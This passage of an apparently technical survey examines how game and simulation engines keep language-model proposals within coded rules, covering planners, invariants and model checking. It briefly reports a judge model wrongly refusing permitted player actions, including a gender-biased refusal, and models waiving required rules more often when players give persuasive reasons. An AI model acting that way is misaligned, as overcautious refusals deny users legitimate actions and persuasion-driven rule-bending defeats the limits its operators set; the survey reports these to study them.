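5. If there are any, further calls write names and descriptions for them and pick their pictures, and code places them in the dungeon.

Enemies have no combat rules of their own. A skeleton archer shoots arrows because its description mentions a bow, so designers don't have to program each monster. But the prose affects the state, as in Concordia. A sentence about the dead rising can put new skeletons on the map.

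Spendlove and Kline ran the combat function ten times in each of several scenarios. The results were mostly sensible. The knight dealt less damage to a strong enemy than to a weak one, and a maimed knight did worse than a healthy one. But swapping a short knife for a massive dragon-slaying sword did not have the expected effect. The knight also never dealt zero damage and never received more than medium damage, even against "a huge, indestructible granite construct".

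The researchers interpret these limits as a design decision that the model made without instructions, apparently to favour the player. A simpler explanation is that the model may have been following the prompt, which tells it to return low, medium or high, or fatal for a defeat, and omits "none". In the one worked example they print, the knight deals medium damage and receives none.

Either way, the code could not have detected a problem. It can check that a damage word is on the scale, but it has no independent standard for how much damage a dragon-slaying sword should do. If the clinic worked like this, the model would choose each dose, and code could keep it within a range but couldn't check whether it was right.

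### A model that writes new operations

Zhou, Basavatia and colleagues (2025), in *STORY2GAME*, go furthest. Before play starts, GPT-4o-mini writes a story, lists the preconditions and effects of each step, and turns the steps into actions in a simple game engine. During play, the engine can also acquire actions that no one planned. Suppose the player types "break bucket", and no such action exists:

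1. The model lists what the action requires, including items, characters, rooms, earlier events, preconditions and effects.
2. The engine creates whatever is missing. If breaking the bucket takes a hammer, a hammer appears in a randomly chosen room, and the bucket gets a new attribute, *broken*, which starts as false.
3. The model looks through the existing actions that involve the bucket and decides which ones the new attribute affects. Filling the bucket with water may now require that it isn't broken.
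4. The engine builds the action, tests it and adds it to the game.
5. The player can break the bucket once the preconditions hold, which here means finding the hammer.

The new action must involve an existing item or character, and rooms cannot have attributes, so nobody can make a room impassable by blowing it up. Within limits like these, the model now determines some of the world's rules.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues generated 90 new actions, three for each of 15 items and 15 characters. About 80% compiled, meaning that the engine could build them and the player could satisfy their preconditions. The researchers judged that about 60% of the 90 also did what a person would expect, so roughly a quarter of the actions that compiled did not. The engine would run such actions without reporting an error. The researchers give the example of a "drop the bag" action that marks the bag as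 dropped but leaves it in the player's inventory, so that it follows the player from room to room.

Naming was a problem here too. When the model built the original story actions, 93% to 97% of them compiled, depending on the length of the story. Failures occurred most often because the model called an object a "Key" in one place and a "Metallic Key" in another. Ignoring adjectives doesn't solve this, because sometimes only an adjective distinguishes two objects. Zhou and colleagues also note that a new action can make the story impossible to finish, and nothing in their engine prevents that.

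A newer study tests the same idea with GPT-5 mini. Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, store the world as a set of facts *w*. An operation consists of three sets: the facts it needs (*Pre*), the facts it adds (*Add*) and the facts it deletes (*Del*). Code applies it only if every fact in *Pre* is in *w*, and the new state is

*w′* = (*w* \ *Del*) ∪ *Add*

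which means the old facts without the deleted ones, plus the added ones. When no existing operation matches the player's text, the model writes a new one.

The test is exact, but the model also writes the *Pre* that the code tests. In the clinic, it could write an operation called "give one extra tablet" whose only precondition is that the nurse holds the key. The code would confirm that she does and apply the operation, and the patient would get a third dose. The model could also write "restock the cabinet", which would break the invariant *s* + *g* = 10. We proved that invariant by checking each of the clinic's three operations, and that method needs a complete list of operations.

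Clerc and colleagues ran 100 sessions of a story based on Little Red Riding Hood, with GPT-5 mini also acting as the player. The basic version reached the story's goal in 52% of sessions. Some sessions got stuck, for instance because the player killed the wolf too early. A second version handles dead ends with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The model suggests events, the search looks for a sequence that makes the goal reachable, and code adds that sequence to the story. This raised completion to 80%, but the share of the player's proposals that went through unchanged fell from 44% to 27%.

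The search makes stories easier to finish but doesn't necessarily make the rules stricter. Clerc and colleagues did not measure how many of the generated operations did what a person would expect, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 mini improves on the 60% from *STORY2GAME*.

### Which mistakes the code can catch

A mistake matters differently depending on whether it gets past the code. The table sorts the clearest cases.

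| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Code stopped a wrong proposal | A player put down a bazooka that didn't exist (PAYADOR); a player tried to improvise an item that the world didn't contain (transformations study) |
| Code accepted a wrong proposal | Entering a kitchen without the key (PAYADOR); two wrong riddle answers (transformations study); three puzzles bypassed (*IVIE*); new actions that compiled but behaved oddly (*STORY2GAME*) |
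| Code refused or mishandled a correct proposal | The turtle's nickname and the fixed order of changes (transformations study); "Key" and "Metallic Key" (*STORY2GAME*) |
| The model proposed nothing when it should have | The wave summoned by guitar (transformations study); the item that a character never handed over (*IVIE*) |

Code stopped the bazooka because the engine stores the inventory and a test checks it. The riddle is more surprising because the engine also stores its answer, but no test compares that answer with what the player typed, so it only serves as information for the model. In the report's terms, "the player has solved the riddle" was a model-judged condition, though it didn't have to be.

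A designer could fix that by having code compare the two strings. But then a player who answers "it's four" when the stored answer is "4" would be rejected, just like the players who called the turtle Hojita. Alternatively, the model could translate the player's words into a name or answer from a stored list, as in *IF:CARGO*'s fixed format, and code could decide what follows. That would solve the nickname problem but help less with riddles, because a lenient model could translate a wrong answer into the right one, especially if it is told which one is right.

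Refusals may be the error that irritates players most, but they can't break a safety property, because a turtle that stays where it is can't cause a forbidden event. Proposals the model fails to make are harmless to safety for the same reason, though both kinds of error can violate liveness properties. Only wrong proposals that code accepts can break a safety property, and they become more common as the model is allowed to do more. *Slice of Life* has none. In PAYADOR they occur wherever a rule exists only in the prompt. When the model writes its own preconditions, they can break any rule that code doesn't enforce separately.

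Another option is to have a second model check the first. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dungeons & Dragons game in which one model tells the story and another approves or rejects what the players type. All nine experienced players who tried it had actions rejected. Two thirds thought the rejections were mostly legitimate, but two thirds also found the checks fairly easy or easy to get around. The judge also rejected actions it should have allowed. It refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost, on the grounds that ghosts aren't physical, and it stopped a female character from exploring alone while allowing a male character to do so. A second model may reduce the number of wrong proposals that get through, but a model still decides whether each proposal follows the rules.

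### How much newer models change

Apart from Clerc and colleagues' study, these engines ran on models released between late 2023 and early 2025, some of which were weak even at the time. In *RPGBENCH*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2025) had models run role-playing games and update the state variables themselves, while code checked every update. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 76.5% of rounds without an error, compared with 20.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, which runs Spendlove and Kline's combat, and 14.7% for GPT-4o-mini, which runs *STORY2GAME* and half of the *IVIE* sessions. The tasks differ, because the model does less of the bookkeeping in these engines than in *RPGBENCH*, but many of the failures above were probably due more to the models than to the designs.

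The closest test of the riddle problem on recent models uses the horror role-playing game Call of Cthulhu. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models short scenes in which a player attempts something. The models had to decide whether the rules require a dice roll or the action is simple enough to succeed automatically. On average, they waived 9.3% of the required rolls but demanded unnecessary rolls in fewer than 0.1% of the routine cases.

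As with the riddle, the models erred in the player's favor. The average error rate rose from 3.6% when players stated their action plainly to 17% when they added a plausible-sounding reason why it should work. Ambiguous scenes may have caused some of the errors, but the scenes were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the wording alone.

Newer models did not do reliably better. GPT-5.4 waived more required rolls than GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 waived fewer than either. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the best models tested, waived 3.6% of them. Suppose a model with that error rate enforced the clinic's two-dose limit from its prompt. If the errors were independent, a patient who asked for a third dose twenty times would have about an even chance of getting one, whereas the check *d* < 2 would refuse every request.

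## Planners that hold the rules while a language model picks the behaviour

In the text-game engines, a model usually proposes a change and code then decides whether to accept it. A planner can reverse that order, so that code first works out which actions the rules currently allow and the model then chooses among them. However persuasively a clinic patient who has already had two doses argues for a third, the model cannot choose "dispense" because it is not among the allowed actions.

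### How a planner stays within its own rules

A *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of operations leading from a starting state to a goal. It works from a *domain*, a formal description of everything that can happen in the world, with a precondition and an effect for each operation. For a set of facts *w* and an operation *η*, planners usually compute the next state with the same formula as Clerc and colleagues' version of Little Red Riding Hood:

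Result(*w*, *η*) = (*w* \ *Del*) ∪ *Add*

Suppose the clinic's patient has had one dose, so *w* contains "nurse has the key", "9 in the cabinet", "1 given" and "1 today". Dispense requires all four facts. It deletes the three counts and adds "8 in the cabinet", "2 given" and "2 today". The fact about the key stays because dispense doesn't delete it. This notation has no arithmetic, so the domain needs a separate version of dispense for each combination of counts, 19 in total for the states the clinic can reach. (Many planners accept numbers directly, which is much less tedious.) None of the 19 versions has "2 today" as a precondition, so none applies once the patient has had two doses that day.

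The planner starts from the initial state, finds the operations whose preconditions hold, computes the state each one leads to, and repeats this from the new states until it reaches the goal. Because it applies only those operations, no sequence it builds can contain an illegal step. A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists.

Soundness is relative to the domain, though. If the designer leaves *d* < 2 out of dispense, the planner can return plans with a third dose, and those plans are all valid under the rules it was given.

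Language models have become much better at planning, so they depend less on planners for that skill. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares models with classical planners on 360 newly generated tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 by writing out the plans itself, while the best classical planner solved 234 within 30 minutes per task. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Some of the models' valid plans ran to hundreds of steps. But nothing in a language model rules out an invalid step, so the researchers ran every plan through a separate validator and discarded those that failed. The reason to give the rules to a planner is now less its skill than its guarantee of valid steps and its modest hardware needs, since the classical planners need only one processor core.

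### Sabre and the problem of sensible characters

An ordinary planner looks only for a way to reach the goal, so it may have characters do absurd things. A merchant might give away a valuable potion because the story needs the hero to have it. Narrative planners also require every action to make sense for the characters who take it. *Sabre* (Ware and Siler, 2021) describes one that does this entirely in code.

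In one story, Tom has to bring a potion home to his grandmother. He has one coin, and a merchant at the market sells potions for one coin each. A bandit likes coins and potions, and a guard punishes criminals. The author's preferences are a *utility function*, a rule that gives each state a number: 2 if Tom gets the potion home, 1 if Tom dies and 0 otherwise. Each character has a utility function too. The merchant's is the number of coins she has, or 0 if she is a criminal.

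Sabre may use an action only if it can explain it for every character who has to consent to it. To explain an action for a character, Sabre must find a plan that begins with the action and meets these conditions:

- The character believes the plan is possible.
- The character believes it will raise their own utility.
- Every later action in the plan also has an explanation.
- No shorter version of the plan would do at least as well.

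Tom's walk to the market passes because he can imagine buying the potion and walking home with it. A free gift from the merchant fails because it would not raise her utility.

Characters' beliefs can be wrong in Sabre. At the start, the merchant doesn't know that Tom has a coin, and Sabre stores the merchant's belief separately from Tom's actual wealth. In a Sabre version of the clinic, the patient could be convinced that the cabinet is full and *s* would not change, whereas in AI Dungeon the patient's remark might have filled the cabinet.

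All this takes a lot of computation. To explain one action, Sabre starts a new search within a character's beliefs, and that search may require further searches within the character's beliefs about others. On two versions of Tom's story, Ware and Siler's planner took an average of 6.2 hours to find a first solution.

### How Halberd replaces the inner searches

Earlier attempts to combine language models with story planners often used the model to guide the search, but Senanayake and Ware (2025), in *Language Models as Narrative Planning Heuristics*, found that models were rarely more accurate guides than the classical methods. Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier (2026), in *Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability*, gave the model a different job. Their planner, Halberd, keeps Sabre's main search but replaces the inner searches with a question to a language model:

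1. Code picks the unfinished story with the lowest estimated total length, which is the number of actions so far plus an estimate of how many are still needed.
2. Code lists every action whose precondition holds in that story's current state.
3. Code writes a prompt containing the setting, the characters' goals, the events so far, the current state, the characters' beliefs and the numbered list of actions.
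4. The model returns the numbers of the actions that make sense for the characters taking them, with a one-sentence reason for each.
5. Code applies the effect of each approved action, which creates one new unfinished story per action. It drops the rejected actions.
6. The search continues until it has enough stories that satisfy the author, or until it has visited 1,000 nodes. A *node* is one unfinished story together with the state it leads to.

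Suppose Tom is at the market, and the list of possible actions includes "Tom buys the potion from the merchant" and "The merchant attacks Tom". Sabre would try both, and for the purchase alone it would start one inner search for Tom and another for the merchant. In Halberd, the language model might approve the purchase and reject the attack, which leaves one new story to continue.

The model replies with numbers from the list, so an action it invents has no number and cannot enter the story. If the code can't read the reply after three attempts, it treats the model as having approved no actions. Halberd then loses a branch of the search, but no unchecked action enters the story.

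Halberd therefore uses the language model for one condition and code for all the others. For example, code checks stored values to see whether the merchant has a potion to sell. The language model judges whether selling it makes sense for her, but only after the sale has passed all the coded tests.

### Far fewer nodes, but more time

Senanayake and colleagues produced 25 stories with Sabre, five in each of five settings, and tried to produce the same number with Halberd on each of four models. A separate program checked whether Sabre could have explained the actions in Halberd's stories.

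| Planner | Nodes visited | Hours | Stories found | Explanations confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabre | 7,393,130 | 3.0 | 25 of 25 | 100% |
| Halberd with Llama 3.3 70B | 3,912 | 65.2 | 22 of 25 | 70% |
| Halberd with Qwen 3 8B | 4,306 | 4.9 | 20 of 25 | 73% |
| Halberd with Qwen 3 30B | 5,173 | 6.1 | 22 of 25 | 73% |
| Halberd with GPT-OSS 120B | 4,590 | 8.3 | 21 of 25 | 85% |

Halberd visited over 99.9% fewer nodes than Sabre, but each one required a model call. Sabre spent about 1.4 milliseconds per node, whereas the fastest version of Halberd took about 4 seconds and the slowest about a minute. GPT-OSS ran on outside servers, so its time isn't directly comparable. The researchers hope that faster models will make the smaller search worthwhile. This seems plausible for long stories, since the number of nodes tends to grow very quickly with length, but the experiment used only short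 ones.

The totals appear to count some of the work more than once, because they add up running counts for stories that came out of the same search. If we count each search once, Sabre visited about 5.6 million nodes in 2.3 hours and Halberd took between 4 and 44 hours, so the conclusion is the same. One hard fantasy story accounts for half of Sabre's total of 7.4 million nodes, and no version of Halberd found it. Without that story, Halberd still visited more than 99.8% fewer nodes than Sabre.

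No version of Halberd solved the fantasy setting under the two stricter author goals. Senanayake and colleagues suggest that the model may have rejected an action the story needed, which could well be right. But a longer search might have found some of the missing stories, because all the failed searches stopped at the 1,000-node limit and Sabre needed about 3,000 nodes even for the easier of the two goals.

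The 70% to 85% in the last column measures agreement with Sabre, which isn't a definitive judge of sensible behaviour. The researchers therefore also asked readers to mark actions that made no sense to them, using four of the settings and the stories from Qwen 3 30B. By this measure, 79% of Sabre's actions and 68% of Halberd's made sense. This 11-point gap is weak evidence because the readers hardly agreed on which actions to mark. Their average agreement was between 0.02 and 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

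Other readers saw one story from each planner and chose the one that made more sense. They picked Sabre's 90 times and Halberd's 89 times, but the results varied by setting. Readers preferred Sabre's crime mysteries by 32 to 12 and Halberd's stories about lovers by 31 to 12, and they split almost evenly in the other two settings. The better planner probably depends on the kind of story, but four settings are too few to show which kinds suit a language model.

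### Why pruning can lose a story but cannot break a rule

Halberd's model sometimes approved actions that readers found senseless, and it may have rejected actions the story needed. Neither mistake can produce an illegal step.

Let *A*(*w*) be the set of operations that the rules allow in state *w*, and let *M*(*w*) be the ones that the model approves. Code builds *M*(*w*) by removing items from *A*(*w*), so *M*(*w*) ⊆ *A*(*w*) whatever the model outputs. Every story that Halberd can build therefore follows the rules, and every state it can reach is reachable under the rules. Any invariant that holds in all states reachable under the rules also holds in every state that Halberd can reach.

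However, a goal that is reachable under the rules may be missing from the smaller set, and then the planner will never find it. In the clinic, suppose the model always rejects the dispense action as out of character for a cautious nurse. The patient would never get a third dose, but only because they would never get any dose at all. Pruning preserves safety properties but can destroy liveness properties. In planning terms, it preserves soundness but not completeness.

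*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) proves the soundness half for a related design. Language models write Python programs that pick the next action from the list of legal ones. If a program returns anything else, the surrounding code substitutes a random legal action. That action may be useless, but it is always legal, so any plan that reaches the goal is valid however bad the program is.

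The best programs solved 563 of 900 test problems, slightly more than the 557 solved by LAMA, a leading classical planner. They solved all 90 problems in each of six domains, but none in two others, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These failures illustrate incompleteness, since a program guaranteed to make only legal moves can still fail to reach the goal if it has no useful strategy for the domain.

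A designer can restore completeness by letting the model rank the options without removing any. In another of their designs, Chen and colleagues have the model write a program that estimates how far each state is from the goal. An estimate of infinity would mark the state as hopeless and could make the search abandon it, so code replaces infinity with a large finite number. The state goes to the back of the queue, but the search will reach it if nothing else works. With finitely many states and enough time, the search is then certain to find a plan if one exists.

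Halberd could do the same with rejected actions. But Halberd uses its model to judge whether a story is believable as well as to guide the search, so stories from the back of the queue would contain actions that the model had rejected as senseless. This may be acceptable in a game that has to reach an ending.

The argument also requires that the model can't touch the rules themselves. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs*, had GPT-5 simplify planning problems by deleting objects, actions and types of fact that seemed irrelevant. This made the planner's preparation faster, often by a factor of ten or more. But for 36 of 175 problems, the simplified version gave no valid plan for the original, because the planner either ran out of time or memory or returned a plan that broke the original rules. (Without simplification, it failed on 14.)

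Deleting an action only shortens the list of options, which does not reduce safety, for the reason above. Deleting a type of fact can be much worse, because preconditions may mention it. If a model removed the daily count *d* as irrelevant to the clinic, the test *d* < 2 would disappear as well.

### Managers that add operations during play

A model can also add to the rules, as in *STORY2GAME*. The Little Red Riding Hood platform of Clerc and colleagues does this in a planner's notation, which makes the difference from Halberd easy to see. In the platform, the player proposes *actions* and the system controls *events*. It has three interchangeable managers that decide what happens each turn.

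In *open generation*, the basic version, the model writes a new action if the player's text matches no existing one. Occasionally, or whenever the player does nothing, code instead picks a random event whose preconditions hold.

The *tree search* version repairs dead ends. It works like open generation until no operation is available, and only then searches for new events, which it tries out on a copy of the world.

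The wolf, Little Red Riding Hood and the grandmother act autonomously. After the player's turn, each of them acts once, in random order. The language model is called separately for each character and chooses an available event, proposes a new one or has the character wait.

Clerc and colleagues scored 100 simulated sessions for each manager on four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1. *Player agency* is the share of the player's proposals that go through unchanged. *Controllability* reflects how much of the story consists of system events and how often those events override the player. *Author intent* reflects how much of the story follows the author's own waypoints and operations. *Robustness* reflects how often sessions reach the goal and how often operations pass their checks.

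| Property | Open generation | Tree search | Autonomous characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player agency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Controllability | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Author intent | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Robustness | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

No manager scores best on every measure. The autonomous characters give the player the most agency, although the researchers had expected them to get in the player's way. They act after the player and don't replace the player's move. Their score for author intent is close to zero, partly because the measure counts every generated event as a departure from the author's plan, even one that fits the story perfectly.

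The agency score measures only whether a proposal goes through, and the "player" was GPT-5 mini, so we don't know how free a person would feel. Scores also varied a lot between sessions, with standard deviations of up to 0.41, and all of them come from a single story.

The tree search may also start too late, because it begins only when no action is possible, and a story can become unrecoverable before then. For example, if the hunter kills the wolf early but can still walk around the forest, the manager detects no dead end.

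All three managers apply the same precondition test as a planner, so in every session, each operation that took effect was legal at that moment. This sounds like Halberd's guarantee, but it is much weaker. In Halberd, the authors fixed the list of operations before the search began. Here the set of operations, *H*, grows during play:

*H* := *H* ∪ {*η*_new}

So "legal" comes to mean "allowed by some operation that the author or the model has written so far".

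The open manager adds a new operation to *H* before testing it. If the test fails, nothing happens that turn, but the operation remains available. Suppose the clinic's patient asks for an extra tablet while holding the key, and the model writes an operation that requires the nurse to have the key. The test fails, but the operation can be used once the patient hands back the key, and it might not mention the daily limit.

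### A strong penalty is not a hard constraint

In all the designs so far, a coded test either allows an operation or blocks it. Code can also express a rule as a penalty, which makes forbidden outcomes less likely without excluding them. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict the next state of a simulated world.

Their system takes several candidate next states. A language model gives candidate *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, and a set of short Python rules scores the same candidate, normally between −1 for "clearly wrong" and 1 for "clearly right". A rule returns 0 when it has nothing to say about the action. Code multiplies each score by the rule's weight and adds up the results to get *E*ᵢ. It then computes

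*p̃*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ · exp(*γE*ᵢ)

and picks the candidate with the highest *p̃*ᵢ. The scale *γ* is 1 plus the difference between the largest and smallest log-probability among the candidates, so the rules get louder when the model is more confident.

Suppose the clinic's patient asks for a third dose, and the model gives probability 0.9 to a state where the nurse hands it over and 0.1 to a state where she refuses. Then *γ* = 1 + ln 9 ≈ 3.2. A rule with weight 1 enforces the daily limit by scoring the third dose −1 and the refusal 0. This lowers the third dose to 0.9 · exp(−3.2) ≈ 0.04, while the refusal stays at 0.1 and wins. *γ* is always large enough for a rule like this to reverse the model's preference if no other rule interferes.

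A second rule might be that the count should rise when a patient asks for a tablet and the nurse agrees. This rule is reasonable, and it gives the third dose a score of 0.6, which brings the total to −0.4. The third dose then gets 0.9 · exp(−1.28) ≈ 0.25, and the patient gets the tablet. A lower weight on the first rule could have the same result. If every candidate broke the limit, the system would still have to pick one.

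Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is "strong but soft", but it works well for their purpose. They tested it with multiple-choice questions about a science simulation (ScienceWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and Minecraft crafting (PlanCraft). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models in the last two columns trained on only 35% to 60% of the data.

| Test | Model | Training on all the data, no rules | Rules as text in the prompt | Rules as scores |
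|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Llama 3.2 1B | 64.4 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-4B | 68.3 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| WebShop | Llama 3.2 1B | 47.5 | 46.1 | 92.2 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-4B | 47.3 | 46.2 | 92.6 |
| PlanCraft | Llama 3.2 1B | 80.5 | 75.0 | 87.7 |
| PlanCraft | Qwen3-4B | 90.1 | 84.5 | 88.4 |

Rules were more useful as code than as text in the prompt in all six cases. In the online shop, the trained models never predicted the result of a search correctly, and the rule scores raised this to 100%. Both models are very small, though, and larger ones follow written instructions better. The wrong answers also came from the 1B model, so picking the right state was probably easier than writing it from scratch.

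In a more open test, the system advised a shopping agent by predicting what each click would lead to. The agent's average reward rose from 0.28 to 0.33 over 100 sessions. The same kind of advice without the rules did not improve the reward.

A soft penalty makes sense because GPT-5-mini wrote the rules based on the smaller models' mistakes, and some of the rules are wrong. On the data used to select them, an active rule scored some wrong candidate above the right one in 7% to 14% of cases. If each rule could veto a candidate, one bad rule would sometimes eliminate the correct answer. With a soft penalty, the other rules and the model can outweigh the bad rule.

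The researchers also tried a "hard mask", which drops every candidate whose rule score falls too far below the best one. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 82.7% to 82.3% with Llama and from 83.7% to 83.6% with Qwen. Dropping candidates outright can make a big difference to what we can guarantee, but this mask still doesn't guarantee that forbidden states are excluded. It compares candidates by their total scores, so a forbidden state stays in if its total is close enough to the best.

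Research on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards, makes the same distinction. *VAM* (2026), a case study in chess, treats a move outside the permitted set as a violation with a fixed penalty. A finite penalty discourages such moves, but the best strategy gives them zero probability only in the limit of an infinite penalty. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) adds that penalties are a poor way to teach a model which actions are permitted. A penalty mixes a fixed rule into a reward that varies by chance, so the model has to infer the rule from noisy evidence.

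A simulator can use both tests that remove actions and penalties that discourage them. The clinic's two-dose limit is true by definition, so a test that removes dispense from the list is the right way to enforce it. How readily a tired nurse gives in to a persuasive patient is a guess about behaviour, and a designer who isn't sure of it would do better with a penalty, which the model can override when the scene justifies it.

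## Proving a property of a game world's code

The test *d* < 2 blocks one operation at one moment. To prove that the clinic's patient never gets a third dose in a day, we have to show that *d* can't reach 3 after any number of turns. The clinic has only 60 reachable states, so we could list them all and check *d* in each. A larger world would have far too many states to list, but an inductive invariant needs only one check per operation.

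### The clinic proof

A statement *I* about the state is an inductive invariant if it meets two conditions:

- *Start.* *I* is true in the initial state.
- *Step.* Whenever *I* is true and an operation's precondition holds, *I* is still true after the operation.

If both conditions hold, *I* is true at the start, so it is true after one operation, so it is true after two, and so on for as long as anyone plays.

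The step condition covers every state in which *I* is true, including states the clinic can never reach, because we are trying to avoid having to find out which states are reachable. A statement can therefore be true in every reachable state and still fail the step condition.

"The cabinet count is never negative", or *s* ≥ 0, is an example. Take the state *s* = 0, *g* = 5, *d* = 0, with the key in the nurse's hands. The statement is true and all three of dispense's tests pass, so the nurse can dispense a dose, and *s* becomes −1. The clinic never reaches this state, because a cabinet that started with ten doses and gave out five still has five, but *s* ≥ 0 doesn't include that information.

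The solution is to prove a stronger property. Let *I* be "*s* ≥ 0 and *s* + *g* = 10", which excludes the troublesome state because 0 + 5 isn't 10. *I* is true at the start, when *s* = 10 and *g* = 0. The table shows the check of the step condition.

| Operation | *s* + *g* = 10 | *s* ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| pass the key | *s* and *g* stay the same | *s* stays the same |
| dispense | *s* falls by 1 and *g* rises by 1, so the sum stays the same | *g* < 10 and *s* + *g* = 10, so *s* was at least 1 and is now at least 0 |
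| new day | *s* and *g* stay the same | *s* stays the same |

The stronger statement is easier to prove than the weaker one because each step can assume more about the state it starts from.

The two-dose limit, *d* ≤ 2, is inductive on its own. It is true at the start, when *d* = 0. Passing the key doesn't change *d*, and a new day sets it to 0. Dispense requires *d* < 2, so because *d* is a whole number, it is at most 1 beforehand and at most 2 afterwards. If the clinic also gave half doses, *d* could be 1.5, pass the test and rise to 2.5 with a full dose.

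The rule that no dose leaves the cabinet while the patient holds the key is about a step between states, so we need an extra variable, *b*, to state it as an invariant. It starts as false, and dispense sets it to true if the patient has the key at that moment. Then "*b* is false" is inductive, because dispense requires the nurse to have the key.

With counts that can't go below zero, *s* + *g* = 10 and *d* ≤ 2 together allow 66 states, six more than the clinic can reach. In one of the extra states, the patient has had two doses today although the cabinet has never given any. The invariant is therefore an *over-approximation*, meaning that it allows every reachable state and some unreachable ones. We could remove the six extra states by adding *d* ≤ *g*, but this is unnecessary for the safety proof because none of them has a third dose.

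### A mansion with no dead ends

*The Teeny Tiny Mansion* (2017) uses the same method on a playable text adventure. C. Xen wrote the game to show that a proof can rule out *dead ends*, states from which the player can no longer win. (The GitHub user nearll reposted Xen's explanation.)

The player controls two characters, Alice and Bob. The mansion has four rooms in a line, Red, West, East and Blue, with a locked door between adjacent rooms. Each door has its own key, and a character can walk through only while carrying it. Characters in the same room can pass keys to each other. Alice has to reach the Red Room and Bob the Blue Room, and neither will leave once there. The characters and keys start in random positions in the two middle rooms.

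A naive version of this game has many dead ends. If Alice enters the Red Room with the blue key, Bob can never get it. The game may also start in a dead end, with both characters in the West Room and all three keys in the East Room. Xen fixed these problems by generating only winnable starting positions and by having each character refuse to enter their final room while the other still needs help. The proof shows that these fixes are enough to prevent dead ends.

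Xen used CBMC, a *model checker* for programs in the language C. A model checker tests a property against all possible behaviours of a system. CBMC translates the code into a large logical formula and searches for values that would violate a stated condition. If it finds some, it prints them, so the programmer gets a concrete failure to investigate. The proof has five parts:

1. *Valid states.* Xen wrote a function that defines a set of valid states. The set has to include every reachable state, and it can include others.
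2. *Start.* CBMC confirms that every starting position is in the set. It covers all of the roughly 4 billion random seeds without running the game for each one.
3. *Step.* CBMC considers every valid state and every action the game allows there, and confirms that the resulting state is also valid.
4. *Solver.* Xen wrote a function that looks at a state and returns a move towards winning. CBMC confirms that the move is always legal.
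5. *Finish.* CBMC confirms that the solver wins within 18 actions from any valid state.

The start and step checks are the two conditions for an inductive invariant, so play never leaves the valid set. The solver checks show that every state in the set has a route to victory. Together, the start, step and solver checks prove that the game has no dead ends.

Xen doesn't have to write the solver perfectly, because a bug in it makes the proof fail and can't make a bad game pass. But a failed proof is ambiguous. The game may have a dead end, the solver may miss a way out that exists, or 18 actions may be too few.

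Following the solver for 18 moves is also slow, because CBMC has to handle all 18 in a single formula. For longer games, Xen replaces the limit with a *progress measure*, a function that gives each state a score. CBMC then confirms that within any four actions the solver either wins or reaches a higher score. Since the game has finitely many states, the score can't rise forever, so the solver must eventually win. This cut the proof time from 15 seconds to 2 on Xen's machine.

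The same approach works for the clinic. Suppose we want to show that the patient can always get another dose while the cabinet has any left. The solver would pass the key if the patient has it, start a new day if *d* = 2, and then dispense. This takes at most three operations.

### Counting dead ends with a matrix

Miller (2017), in *Adventure Games and Eigenvalues*, proved the same result without a solver function or a progress measure. The mansion has 2,049 states, including one for a finished game. Miller imagined a player who picks every action at random and put the chance of moving from each state to each other state into a 2,049 × 2,049 matrix. The number of eigenvalues equal to 1 is the number of traps, which are groups of states the player can never leave once inside.

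The finished state is also a trap. Miller made a second matrix in which a finished game restarts, and compared the number of traps in the two matrices. If the game has no dead ends, the finished state and all the states of normal play merge into one trap, and the number stays the same. If there is a dead end, restarted games eventually fall into it, so the finished state no longer belongs to any trap and the number drops by one.

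The matrix also shows how much a bug matters. Without the rule that characters must help each other first, the random player would get stuck in 71.3% of games. Miller's method shows that 14 actions is the smallest limit that could work in Xen's proof. When Miller put 14 into Xen's code, the proof failed because Xen's solver doesn't always take the shortest route.

### When a language model plays

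A language model could control Alice and Bob by reading the state and picking an action from the game's list, much as Halberd's model picks from a planner's list. Xen's proof doesn't depend on how the player chooses, so we can see which conclusions still hold.

| Claim | What has to be true | With a language model as the player |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing bad is reachable | No sequence of legal actions leads to a bad state | Still proved |
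| A winning path always exists | From every reachable state, at least one sequence of legal actions wins | Still proved |
| The game will be won | Every sequence of actions the player might choose wins | Not proved |

The claim about a winning path survives, even though it mentions winning, because "no dead ends" is a safety property. Entering a dead end is a bad event, and a finite run that ends in one refutes the claim.

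"The game will be won" is a liveness property. It holds when Xen's solver plays, but may not hold when a language model does, because the model can choose different moves. As in the clinic, the characters could pass a key back and forth forever. A model that sees only the current state and always gives the same answer to the same prompt will loop forever if it ever returns to an earlier state.

If there are no dead ends, Miller's random player is certain to win eventually, and so is a language model that gives every legal action a probability of at least *ε* on every turn. From any reachable state, some path wins within 14 actions, so each stretch of 14 turns has at least an *ε*¹⁴ chance of a win. With *ε* = 1%, this lower bound is 10⁻²⁸, which is too small for the guarantee to be useful in practice. We also have no way of knowing whether a model gives every legal action that minimum probability.

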